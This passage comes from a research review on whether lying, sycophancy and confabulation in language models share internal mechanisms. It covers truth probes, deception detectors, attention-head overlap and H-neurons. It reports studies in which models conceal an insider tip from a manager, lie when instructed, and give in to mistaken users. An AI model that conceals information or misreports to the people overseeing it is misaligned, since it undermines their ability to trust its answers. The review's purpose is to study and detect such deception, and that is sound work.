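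Shkolnikov ran a test of this kind on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The models played a trading system that had acted on inside information and then had to say whether it had received any. Gemma's preference for denying it was 33 percentage points higher when the prompt said that the manager didn't know than when the manager already knew. For Qwen, the difference was 13 points. The effect depended heavily on the wording of the question. For Gemma, it was 59 points with positive wording and 8 with negative wording.

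The prompt in which the manager already knew also reminded the model that it had received the information early, which alone could have made a truthful answer more likely. Telling the models to maximize returns made them more likely to conceal the tip even when concealment would lose the profits. This suggests that they concealed it out of habit, though Shkolnikov treats the comparison as exploratory.

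Even a clean result here wouldn't answer the question about Ann and Bob. Louise would drop her story about Chicago if she learned that her customer was a meteorologist, whether or not she had ever thought about the weather there. Adjusting to the listener shows that a speaker wants the listener to believe something, but not that the speaker's own belief about the fact played any part.

### Why the failures need not have much in common

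An honest answer to a factual question depends on several steps:

1. **Recall.** The network retrieves the fact.
2. **Recognizing a gap.** If it retrieves nothing usable, this has to make the model more likely to decline.
3. **Judging a statement.** If the user or the prompt proposes an answer, the network has to compare it with what it has retrieved.
4. **Reporting.** The result has to determine what the model asserts.

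A confabulating model fails at recall and judgment. Its reporting may still work, since it gives the correct answer once someone supplies the fact. A lying model recalls the fact and often judges it correctly, but reports something else. Sycophancy can either change the judgment (updating) or leave it intact and outweigh it in the report (overriding). In an indifferent model, recall and judgment may work, but they don't affect the report.

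A weather station can likewise display the wrong temperature because its sensor failed, because someone wired the display to show the wrong sign, or because someone taped a printed number over the screen. All three faults produce a wrong reading, but no single repair fixes them all, and there is no reason to look for one part of the station that causes every wrong reading.

The failures also have different origins. Models guess about strangers' birthdays because such facts follow no pattern and most tests reward guessing. They give in to users at least partly because later training makes them agreeable, and they lie on request because developers train them to follow instructions. There is no obvious reason for these separate pressures to all act on one component.

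Smith and colleagues expect the simpler kinds of deception to use separate mechanisms. They also point out that a system can behave in a regular way without any part of the system representing that regularity. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, because its search keeps finding that they win. It needs no internal feature for them. A model's honesty could result in the same way from many separate computations that each happen to favor a true statement.

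To decide whether two failures are separate, Baez and colleagues borrow a standard from cognitive science. The best evidence there is a *double dissociation*, in which one kind of damage impairs the first process but spares the second, and another kind does the reverse.

One experiment partly separated lying from confabulation. Turning off 12 attention heads largely stopped Llama-3.1-8B from lying on request but did not remove its ordinary errors. Supplying a missing fact should do the reverse, stopping a confabulation but not an instructed lie, though this changes the prompt, not the network. A stricter test would strengthen the network's signal for unknown names until the model declined to answer instead of confabulating, then check whether it could still lie about things it knew.

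A double dissociation would show that the two failures differ somewhere, but they could still have much in common.

### Why a network might have one truth signal

The best argument for a common part starts from what a model learns before it is trained as a chatbot. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that separating true statements from false ones helps a model predict text, even though it has to predict both, because true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to also write that the Earth is flat, so a model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second.

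They tested this with a tiny model and artificial text. Each sequence states two facts, such as the capital of France and the nationality of Churchill. With probability *ρ* both are correct, and otherwise both attributes are random. A model that ignores whether the first statement was true has to give the correct second attribute a probability of about *ρ* every time. A model that checks the first statement can be nearly certain after a truth and spread its bets after a falsehood. With many possible attributes, checking reduces the average prediction error by

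*−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)* bits.

This is largest, at 1 bit, when half the sequences are true. It falls to about 0.08 bits when 99% are true, but even that was enough for a truth signal to develop.

The tiny model has a single layer, so Ravfogel and colleagues could work out how it computes the signal:

1. It compares the attribute it has stored for France with the one in the text.
2. If they match, their contributions to the activation partly cancel, which leaves a shorter list of numbers in the geometric sense. A mismatch leaves a longer one.
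3. A standard component called layer normalization rescales every activation to the same length. This magnifies what is left after a match, including the prediction for the next fact.

As a result, the model makes a confident prediction after a true statement and a vague one after a false statement. Without the rescaling, no simple probe could separate the true cases from the false ones.

The truth signal also developed late. In a version with 512 subjects and 99% true sequences, the model memorized the facts within about 1,000 training batches, but the signal appeared only after about 7,500. Somewhat larger transformers trained on real facts in English went through the same two stages. This order makes sense, because a network can't compare a statement with a fact it hasn't stored.

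The evidence that real text works like this is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the events were false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance predicts. But annotators labelled an event false if the article presented it as not having happened, such as a strike that workers called off. An accurate article can contain several such events, so their clustering is weak evidence about whether false claims cluster.

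A test on Llama-3-8B is more convincing. The model completed statements about which language someone speaks, and the correct language was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Pushing the activations along the truth direction tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after the false sentences. So the model uses its representation of whether earlier text is true to predict what follows, at least for this type of fact. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one possible route to a truth signal, and probably not the only one.

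If they are right, a single truth signal could work across many subjects, and a model could use it both to answer honestly and to lie. But in the tiny model this signal does nothing to keep the output honest. After a false statement, it makes the model less likely to give the next fact correctly, because an unreliable writer would probably get that fact wrong too.

### Reused parts and traits of character

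Networks also reuse components. A model has a limited number of attention heads, and a head that moves information about a named subject can help with many tasks. Lying, agreeing and answering honestly all require the model to retrieve a fact and produce a claim about it, so they are likely to share some components even without a mechanism for honesty.

That makes overlap easy to find and hard to interpret. Pandey compared the most important heads for sycophancy with those for tasks unrelated to correctness, such as judging a text's sentiment, and found four to seven times as much overlap as chance would produce. To support the claim that two kinds of falsehood share a mechanism, researchers therefore need to find more overlap than this, not just more than chance.

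A third argument is that honesty may be a trait of the character a chatbot is trained to play, so training that weakens it could increase lying, flattery and invention all at once, even if each uses its own components. Ravfogel and colleagues relate their hypothesis to earlier work which proposed that models learn to imitate different kinds of writer, some truthful and some not. Later training then teaches a chatbot to write consistently as one helpful assistant.

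The breadth of emergent misalignment makes this plausible, but the trait need not cover everything people call honesty. Even a very honest person makes mistakes about facts they never learned, and a model with an honest character could confabulate for the same reason. At most, the trait would make the model more willing to admit that it doesn't know.

### What "shared" can mean

These arguments support different claims, and a phrase such as "a shared honesty mechanism" can mean any of them.

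A *shared truth signal* means that the network represents falsehood in the same way whether it is about to lie, flatter or answer honestly. Ravfogel and colleagues' argument supports such a signal. A probe trained on one kind of falsehood would then work on the others, except confabulations, where the model has no judgment about truth to represent. But a shared signal wouldn't show that lying and flattery share a fault, because honest answers use it too.

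The shared signal may not affect the model's answers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B has some truth directions that work across many subjects and others specific to one. Steering along the specific directions made the model favor correct answers, but steering along a general one made it slightly worse at choosing them.

*Shared control over reporting* means that the same components control whether the truth signal determines what the model claims. This is closer to what most people would call an honesty mechanism. To show it, researchers would need an intervention that turns both lies and sycophantic answers into true ones without changing the truth signal. Lies and overriding are the most likely to share this control, because both go wrong at the reporting step. Confabulation is the least likely to share it, since its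 reporting step may work correctly.

Researchers can easily confuse control over reporting with the truth signal, and the reversal that Campbell and colleagues found in a lying model could involve either. Finding the same attention heads at work in two tasks doesn't settle the matter because, as Pandey notes, a head can write different information in each task, and the same information can come from different heads.

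A *shared cause of failure* is something that produces several kinds of falsehood through separate components, such as a weakened character trait or a training reward for pleasing answers. Researchers can test for one by changing the suspected cause and seeing which failures rise or fall together. If training a model only to stop flattering people also made it lie less when it had a goal, flattery and lying would share a cause, even if researchers found no attention head or activation pattern involved in both.

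## Experiments that compare lying, sycophancy and confabulation directly

The claim that there is a shared truth signal is the easiest of these to test, because researchers can train a probe on one kind of falsehood and test it on another. Ying and colleagues did this with Llama 3.3 70B, starting with five kinds of statement: definitions ("A triangle has three sides"), facts about the world, logic, fiction ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethics. In all but the ethics examples, the user asks for a fact and the researchers insert a true or false statement as the model's reply.

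A probe trained on any one of the five kinds worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions and tested on facts had an AUROC of 0.99. The same probes scored about 0.55 on sycophantic answers, which is close to chance.

### Why a truth probe might miss sycophancy

To collect sycophantic answers, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and math questions, first alone and then with the biography of an invented expert (such as a 35-year-old Google DeepMind researcher with a PhD from MIT) who favored one option. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a sycophantic lie. They paired each case with one in which the same expert favored the model's original answer and the model kept it.

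Because the model agrees with the user in both halves of the pair, a probe can succeed only by detecting whether the answer matches what the model said before the expert spoke, not by detecting agreement.

But the model's belief may have changed. It switched answers on only 8.5% of the questions, more often when it had been unsure and when its first answer had been wrong. If it updated its belief because of what the expert said, its truth signal would mark the expert's answer as true, and a truth probe should fail in the same way these probes did.

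Ying and colleagues partly guarded against this by keeping only cases where the model had given its first answer a probability above 0.5. Keeping only cases where that answer was correct gave similar results. Both filters make pure ignorance less likely, but a model that is 55% sure can still reasonably follow an expert. So the experiment doesn't establish that the model was knowingly misreporting when it gave these answers.

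A probe trained on the sycophantic pairs themselves had an AUROC above 0.95, so the activations do differ between the two halves. The model might represent the expert's answer as false, or only as different from the one it would have chosen by itself.

The transfer was better before chat training. Probes trained on four of the five kinds (all but ethics) scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter chat model and 0.59 in the 8-billion one. In two Qwen models, a similar separation appeared only when the researchers constrained the probes' weights more tightly. Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation may explain why chat models are more sycophantic. But the drop could also occur because chat training makes a model readier to believe its users. Its truth signal would then match what users say more often, and a truth probe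 would miss more of its sycophancy.

The probes also scored about 0.55 on what Ying and colleagues call expectation-inverted lying. The researchers prompt the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and count a *true* statement as the lie because the user expects a false one. By this report's definitions, a true statement that matches the model's belief isn't a knowing misreport, whatever the user expects.

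The AUROC of 0.55 is still informative because the labels are reversed. A probe that tracked only truth would score near 0, and one that tracked only whether the reply was what the user had asked for would score near 1. These two properties coincide in the original training data, since a user who asks for a fact wants a true statement. A probe that had learned a mixture of both would score near the middle, so 0.55 may come from two signals cancelling out rather than from the absence of any signal.

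### A general direction or a blend

Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the kinds of statement, including the sycophantic and expectation-inverted ones. It did about as well on each kind as a probe trained on that kind alone. They conclude that the model has directions that separate honest from dishonest statements of every kind, but that training a probe on only one kind doesn't find them.

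A direction can have this property even if it doesn't correspond to a single variable in the network. Suppose true and false factual statements differ in only one coordinate of the activations, which is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and honest and sycophantic agreement differ in the same way in a second coordinate. A probe trained on the factual statements uses the first coordinate and has an AUROC of 0.5 on sycophancy. A probe trained on both datasets adds the two coordinates and has an AUROC of 1.0 on each. This imaginary network has no general representation of honesty, yet it produces the pattern Ying and colleagues found.

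A better test would be to train a probe on every kind of falsehood except one and then try it on the one left out. A probe that detects a general variable should work there, while one that combines several narrower features would work only if the new kind happened to use one of them.

Ying and colleagues themselves consider the blend a possible explanation, and some of their other results favor it. They removed the information that identified one kind of truth and trained new probes on the remaining kinds. Each new probe still worked on the kind it was trained on but failed on some of the others, and which ones it failed on depended on which kind they had removed. In a simple model fitted to all these results, most of the information lay in directions shared by three to six kinds, such as one shared by definitions, logic and ethics. Little lay in a direction common to all kinds or in directions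 specific to one.

Their steering experiment is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. They steered the smaller Llama-3.1-8B along each direction and compared the probability of the correct answer to a factual question with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along the specific directions raised the correct answer's log-probability relative to the wrong answer's by 0.05 on average, which increased its odds by about 5%. Steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07, which reduced the odds by about 7%.

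These tiny changes were largest on questions where the model already strongly favored the right answer, so steering mostly adjusted its confidence and did not correct its mistakes. The test also favored the specific directions, since most of them came from factual statements and all the test questions were factual. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. Steering a model while a user presses it to agree would more fairly test whether the general direction affects honesty at all.

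### What a small cosine similarity means

Many of the experiments above use cosine similarity to judge whether two mechanisms are related. Ying and colleagues found that this can be seriously misleading, because the ordinary cosine between their probes was near zero for most pairs, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly.

The activations they studied are lists of 8,192 numbers, but nearly all the variation lies along fewer than 100 directions. A probe's weights along the remaining directions hardly affect its scores, though they count fully in the cosine. Ying and colleagues therefore weighted each direction by how much the activations vary along it:

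*similarity = (a · Σb) / √((a · Σa)(b · Σb))*

Here *a* and *b* are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

The formula gives exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe was trained for that data and is almost always right, any probe whose scores correlate with it will also do well. This makes the near-perfect fit less surprising.

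Luikham found nearly unrelated directions for instructed and spontaneous deception, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found nearly unrelated directions for agreeing with false claims and agreeing with true ones. The warning about small cosines applies to these results too. Both studies computed their directions from average activations, which are probably less prone to this problem than probe weights, but small cosines alone don't show that the mechanisms are separate.

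### Probes for particular kinds of deception

If truth and deception signals only partly overlap, a detector built for one kind of lie should detect that kind better than a general detector does. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* tested this on Gemma 2 9B. The researchers wrote dishonest instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and concealment. They put the same factual statements after an honest instruction and after a dishonest one, then trained probes to tell which instruction the model had received.

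They tested the probes on ten sets of the model's own answers. A standard probe, trained on an instruction to pretend to be deceptive, averaged an AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe for general use averaged 0.721, and choosing the best of the 16 types for each set raised the average to 0.797.

The last figure is somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the winning probes using the same answers on which they scored them. With 16 probes to choose from, one will often do well by luck. But part of the advantage is real. When the researchers chose a probe on half of each set and tested it on the other half, it came first again in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance.

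It is less certain that the winning probes detect the type of deception they are named after. In a further test, the researchers prompted the model to produce each of the 16 types. The matching probe ranked in the top three for eight types, compared with three expected by chance. For evasion, hoaxes and forgery, many other probes also did well.

The wording of the instruction accounted for 71% of the variation in the probes' scores, while the choice of facts accounted for 2.5%. The researchers conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive, but a more cautious reading is that they detect what the model has been told to do. In one example, the prompt casts the model as a Boeing spokesperson, and a customer asks whether the company knew about software problems before two crashes. The standard probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. The researchers suspect that it responds when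 the model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie. The same confounding of truthfulness with obedience may have affected Ying and colleagues' probes.

The researchers also wrote seven control instructions, including ones for hallucination and ignorance, and the resulting probes formed a group apart from the deception probes. This split may not show how lying differs from confabulation, because the control group also includes jokes, role-play and privacy, so a missing fact is unlikely to be what its members have in common. Two of the deception types come closer to confabulation and sycophancy. The instruction for bluffing, which is to answer confidently despite being unsure, produced a probe that grouped with the one for overt lies. The probe for adjusting claims to what the listener wants to hear grouped with the ones for hoaxes and for pretending to have knowledge.

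These groupings apply only to instructions. The training statements were simple facts, such as the size of the blue whale, so the model was neither ignorant nor really bluffing. The experiment also didn't verify ignorance. Because it included no intervention, it provides evidence about whether types of deception share a signal, but not about whether they share a mechanism that controls what the model reports.

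### When mixing lies doesn't help

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) also trained probes on several types of lie at once, but got worse results. They trained the probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four sets of lies from an existing benchmark whose labels are based on separate checks of what the models believed. The table gives the AUROC of a simple probe on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at two depths in the network. The last column is for a probe trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half, using activations after the follow-up question "Was your last response deceptive?"

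| Test set | Probe at 20% depth | Probe at 66% depth | Probe trained on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of a false claim about itself | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer about hazardous science | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The last column makes it unlikely that the poor scores come from missing information. In the fourth row, the ordinary probe ranks the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the network represents false denials of dangerous knowledge in the opposite way to ordinary fabrications.

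I'd look first at the honest answers in that row, in which the model admits it knows how to do something dangerous, whereas the lies resemble the polite refusals that chat training encourages. A probe that detects behavior unlike a well-trained assistant's would flag the admissions and not the lies, even if the model didn't represent lies in reverse. Moustafa and colleagues acknowledge that safety training and the gap between the training and test data may both contribute.

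Moustafa and colleagues' probes trained on the full mixture were not the best on any test set, but that mixture contained none of the four kinds of falsehood in the table. Mixed training worked well for Ying and colleagues, whose mixture included every kind of falsehood they later tested. Both results are consistent with different kinds of lie having partly overlapping signals, so that a probe works on the kinds it was trained on and on closely related ones. Neither paper tested confabulation.

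### The attention heads behind agreement and lying

Pandey looked for shared components instead of shared directions. For each task, he ranked the attention heads by how much their average output differed between two sets of prompts. He then compared the top √N of the N heads across tasks, a cutoff at which two unrelated rankings would share about one head by chance.

Pandey tested twelve models, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, sycophancy and what Pandey calls factual lying shared between 40% and 87% of their top heads, with a median of 67%. Instructed lying shared fewer with sycophancy, between 25% and 74% in the seven models where Pandey compared them.

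What these numbers mean depends on the prompts. The table sets Pandey's three comparisons beside Ying and colleagues' test of sycophancy.

| Comparison | One set of cases | The other set | Point of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey, sycophancy | User proposes a wrong answer and asks whether it is correct | User proposes the right answer | Before the reply |
| Pandey, factual lying | Model has to judge a false statement | Model has to judge a true statement | Before the reply |
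| Pandey, instructed lying | Prompt supplies a wrong answer and tells the model to assert it | Prompt tells the model to answer truthfully | Before the reply |
| Ying and colleagues, sycophancy | Model agrees with the user against its earlier answer | Model agrees with a user who shares its earlier answer | During the reply |

In the first row, the two sets differ in whether the user is wrong, so the ranking of heads would be the same whether the model then agrees or objects. In the second row, the model only has to say whether a statement is true, so nobody lies. Both comparisons therefore pick out heads that respond to a false claim in the prompt. Pandey acknowledges that "lying" here means a signal that separates true from false assertions. Under that definition, the overlap supports a shared truth signal but gives little support for a shared mechanism for lying and sycophancy.

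One of Pandey's controls supports this reading. In Gemma-2-2B, sycophancy and factual lying share 13 of the top 15 heads. The overlap stayed at 13 when Pandey replaced factual lying with another task that requires judging correctness, and fell to 5 when the task no longer required that judgment.

Instructed lying and sycophancy share 6 heads in the same model, only one more than the 5 they share when the task involves no judgment of correctness. The overlap is far larger in some other models, such as Qwen3-8B, where they share 25 of 34 heads. But only the prompts with an instruction to lie contain a wrong answer, so heads that detect wrong answers could appear in the ranking for lying even if they don't help produce the lie.

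Pandey also traced connections between heads by swapping activations along one connection at a time and measuring the effect on the output. In Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4, the effects of individual connections correlated at 0.97 or more across the three tasks. This is much better evidence of common processing than a ranking, because it measures influence on the output, but it leaves the same ambiguity about what the processing is for.

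### Silencing the shared heads

Silencing these heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with wrong users from 28% to 81%, so they normally reduce such agreement. Its accuracy in judging statements hardly changed, so the heads are necessary only for disagreeing with wrong users, although they are active in both tasks.

Other models behave differently. Qwen3-8B initially agreed with every wrong user, and silencing its shared heads lowered agreement by 61 points. Its accuracy in judging statements was 50% before and after. Pandey counts this as preserved accuracy, but guessing would also score 50% on true/false questions, so the model had no above-chance accuracy to lose. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the outputs of all 57 shared heads with their averages had no clear effect, which Pandey attributes to the model having other routes to the same result.

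A second intervention, in which Pandey removed the direction that separates wrong users from right ones, worked more consistently. Agreement with wrong users rose from 10.5% to 100% in Gemma-2-27B and by 27 percentage points in Llama-3.3-70B. We would expect this if these models use a truth signal to object to mistakes, because without it they would fail to distinguish wrong users from right ones and would agree with both.

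Pandey also concludes that when these models are sycophantic they "register the error and agree anyway". This is a claim about the cases where a model gives in, so evidence about how it resists doesn't settle it. Pandey does not describe checking that a model knew the answer to each question. Gemma-2-2B judged 69% of statements correctly. If it guessed with even odds whenever it lacked the fact, it knew the answer to only about 38% of the questions. The other 62% are more than enough to account for all of its original sycophancy, so the model may have agreed with wrong users only when it didn't know the answer.

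Pandey also used the logit lens to compare trials in which the model agreed with a wrong user to trials in which it objected. In Gemma-2-2B and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the gap between the two groups was larger in the later middle layers than at the end. Pandey interprets this as later layers overriding a correct judgment. The gap alone can't show that, because if the model had registered the error equally well in both groups, one would expect them to look alike until the override began. Following the sycophantic trials alone would be more informative, since it would show whether the model favors the right answer at first. In Llama-3.1-70B, the gap grew until the last layer.

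The training experiments give stronger evidence that detecting an error is separate from reporting it. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B has the same base weights as Llama-3.1-70B but newer chat training. Its sycophancy rate was 3.5%, compared with 39% for the older model, while the share of top heads common to sycophancy and factual lying fell only from 79% to 71%. Pandey then trained two smaller models on 1,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies to users who were right or wrong. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. A probe trained to distinguish wrong users from right ones still transferred to false and true statements about as well as before, and its AUROC changed by no more than 0.026.

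So developers can change how often a model acts on its truth signal without changing the signal much. Measuring whether the same training also made the models less willing to lie would have tested for a shared cause.

### Same heads, different directions

Pandey found that sycophancy and judgments of truth share many heads, while Ying and colleagues found almost no transfer between the two. Shared heads can write different information in each task, which partly explains the apparent conflict. Pandey found this for opinions. Agreement on questions without a right answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, used many of the same heads as agreement on facts, but the directions were nearly perpendicular, with cosines below 0.14.

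For factual sycophancy, the heads also wrote in similar directions. The average cosine between the top heads' outputs for mistaken users and for false statements ranged from 0.43 to 0.81 across six models, although in several models a few heads wrote in opposing directions. Consistent with this, probes transferred with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in the smallest, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Shared heads writing in different directions therefore can't be the whole explanation.

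Pandey proposes that Ying and colleagues' probes failed because they picked up details specific to each task, while a direction computed from averages keeps only what the tasks have in common. This explanation doesn't fit Pandey's own method very well, because the probes that transferred at 0.83 to 0.85 were ordinary logistic regressions on the full activations, the same general type that Ying and colleagues used.

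A simpler explanation is that the comparisons differ. Pandey's sycophancy probe learns to detect when a user is wrong, which is nearly the same task as detecting a false statement, so it should be expected to transfer. Ying and colleagues' probe has to detect when a model has abandoned its earlier answer to a hard question after input from an expert. A network could easily have a good detector for user errors and make little use of it in those cases.

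One could check this by applying Pandey's probe to Ying and colleagues' pairs, both at the end of the prompt and during the reply. The test would include only questions that the model answers the same way across many neutral wordings. If the probe still marked the expert as wrong during the reply, updating could not explain the model's agreement.

### Neurons linked to confabulation and compliance

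Neither of these experiments includes answers given in ignorance. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started from wrong answers to plain trivia questions and then looked for a link to sycophancy. It studied single neurons, the units inside a network's MLPs, in six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

They sampled ten answers to each question and kept 1,000 questions that a model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always got wrong without admitting doubt. For every neuron, they measured its share of the MLP's output while the model wrote the key words of its answer. They then trained a classifier to separate right answers from wrong ones, with a penalty that pushed most of its weights to zero. The H-neurons are those whose remaining weights counted towards a wrong answer, between about 1 and 35 in every 100,000 neurons.

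On new trivia questions, the classifiers were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for equal numbers of random neurons. On questions about invented things, such as who makes a nonexistent medicine, accuracy ranged from 97% in Llama-3.3-70B to 43% in Llama-3.1-8B, which is worse than guessing. Random neurons are a fairly weak baseline. A classifier given only the question would be a stronger one, since Kazei's results on small models showed how much one can predict about a wrong answer from the question alone.

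Gao and colleagues' rule for choosing wrong answers does not establish that the model lacks the right answer. Like Simhi and colleagues' test, it groups honest errors with confabulations and keeps the wording of each question fixed. Ten samples per question are enough to separate stable wrong answers from scattered ones. Repeating the search for H-neurons on each group would show whether these neurons are specific to confabulation.

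Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3 and gave the models four tests:

- questions with a false premise, such as one about a cat's feathers;
- passages with misleading information, such as false claims about Marie Curie;
- users who challenge a correct answer;
- requests for harmful help, such as making a weapon.

Turning the neurons up generally made the models accept more false premises, follow more misleading passages, abandon more correct answers and fulfil more harmful requests. Turning them down generally did the reverse. The effect was not always steady; in Gemma-3-4B, for instance, agreement with mistaken users first rose and then fell as the researchers increased the factor.

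This is the most direct evidence here that confabulation and sycophancy have something in common, because the researchers identified the neurons using confabulation and then changed sycophancy by intervening on them. The sycophancy test also partly checks what the model knows, since the model has given the right answer before the user objects. But Gao and colleagues did not measure a truth signal during the intervention, so the neurons could make a model ignore what it knows or weaken its ability to tell that the user is wrong.

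They interpret the common factor as over-compliance, a tendency to give people what they ask for even at the cost of truth or safety. On this account, a model that invents an answer is complying with the expectation that it will give one. The test with harmful requests is important because it has little to do with truth, since a model fails it by giving a correct recipe for a weapon. In all four tests, the right response is to object or decline, and the H-neurons may simply make objecting less likely. That would connect them with the balance between answering and refusing that other researchers found in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen.

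The H-neurons seem to predate chat training. Classifiers trained on the chat models also predicted wrong answers in the corresponding base models, and chat training changed the H-neurons' weights less than those of most other neurons. Compliance is a strange description of what these neurons do in a base model, which has not yet learned to serve a user. They may originally respond to something simpler, such as weak recall, and chat training may later attach to it a tendency to answer anyway. Ferrando and colleagues found a similar history for the signal that marks unknown names.

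Gao and colleagues' four tests don't include lying, and adding it would help to separate compliance from honesty. If the neurons control compliance, turning them up should make a model more willing to lie when a user asks it to. It should have much less effect on whether a model conceals an insider tip from its manager, because nobody requested that lie and it serves the model's goal.
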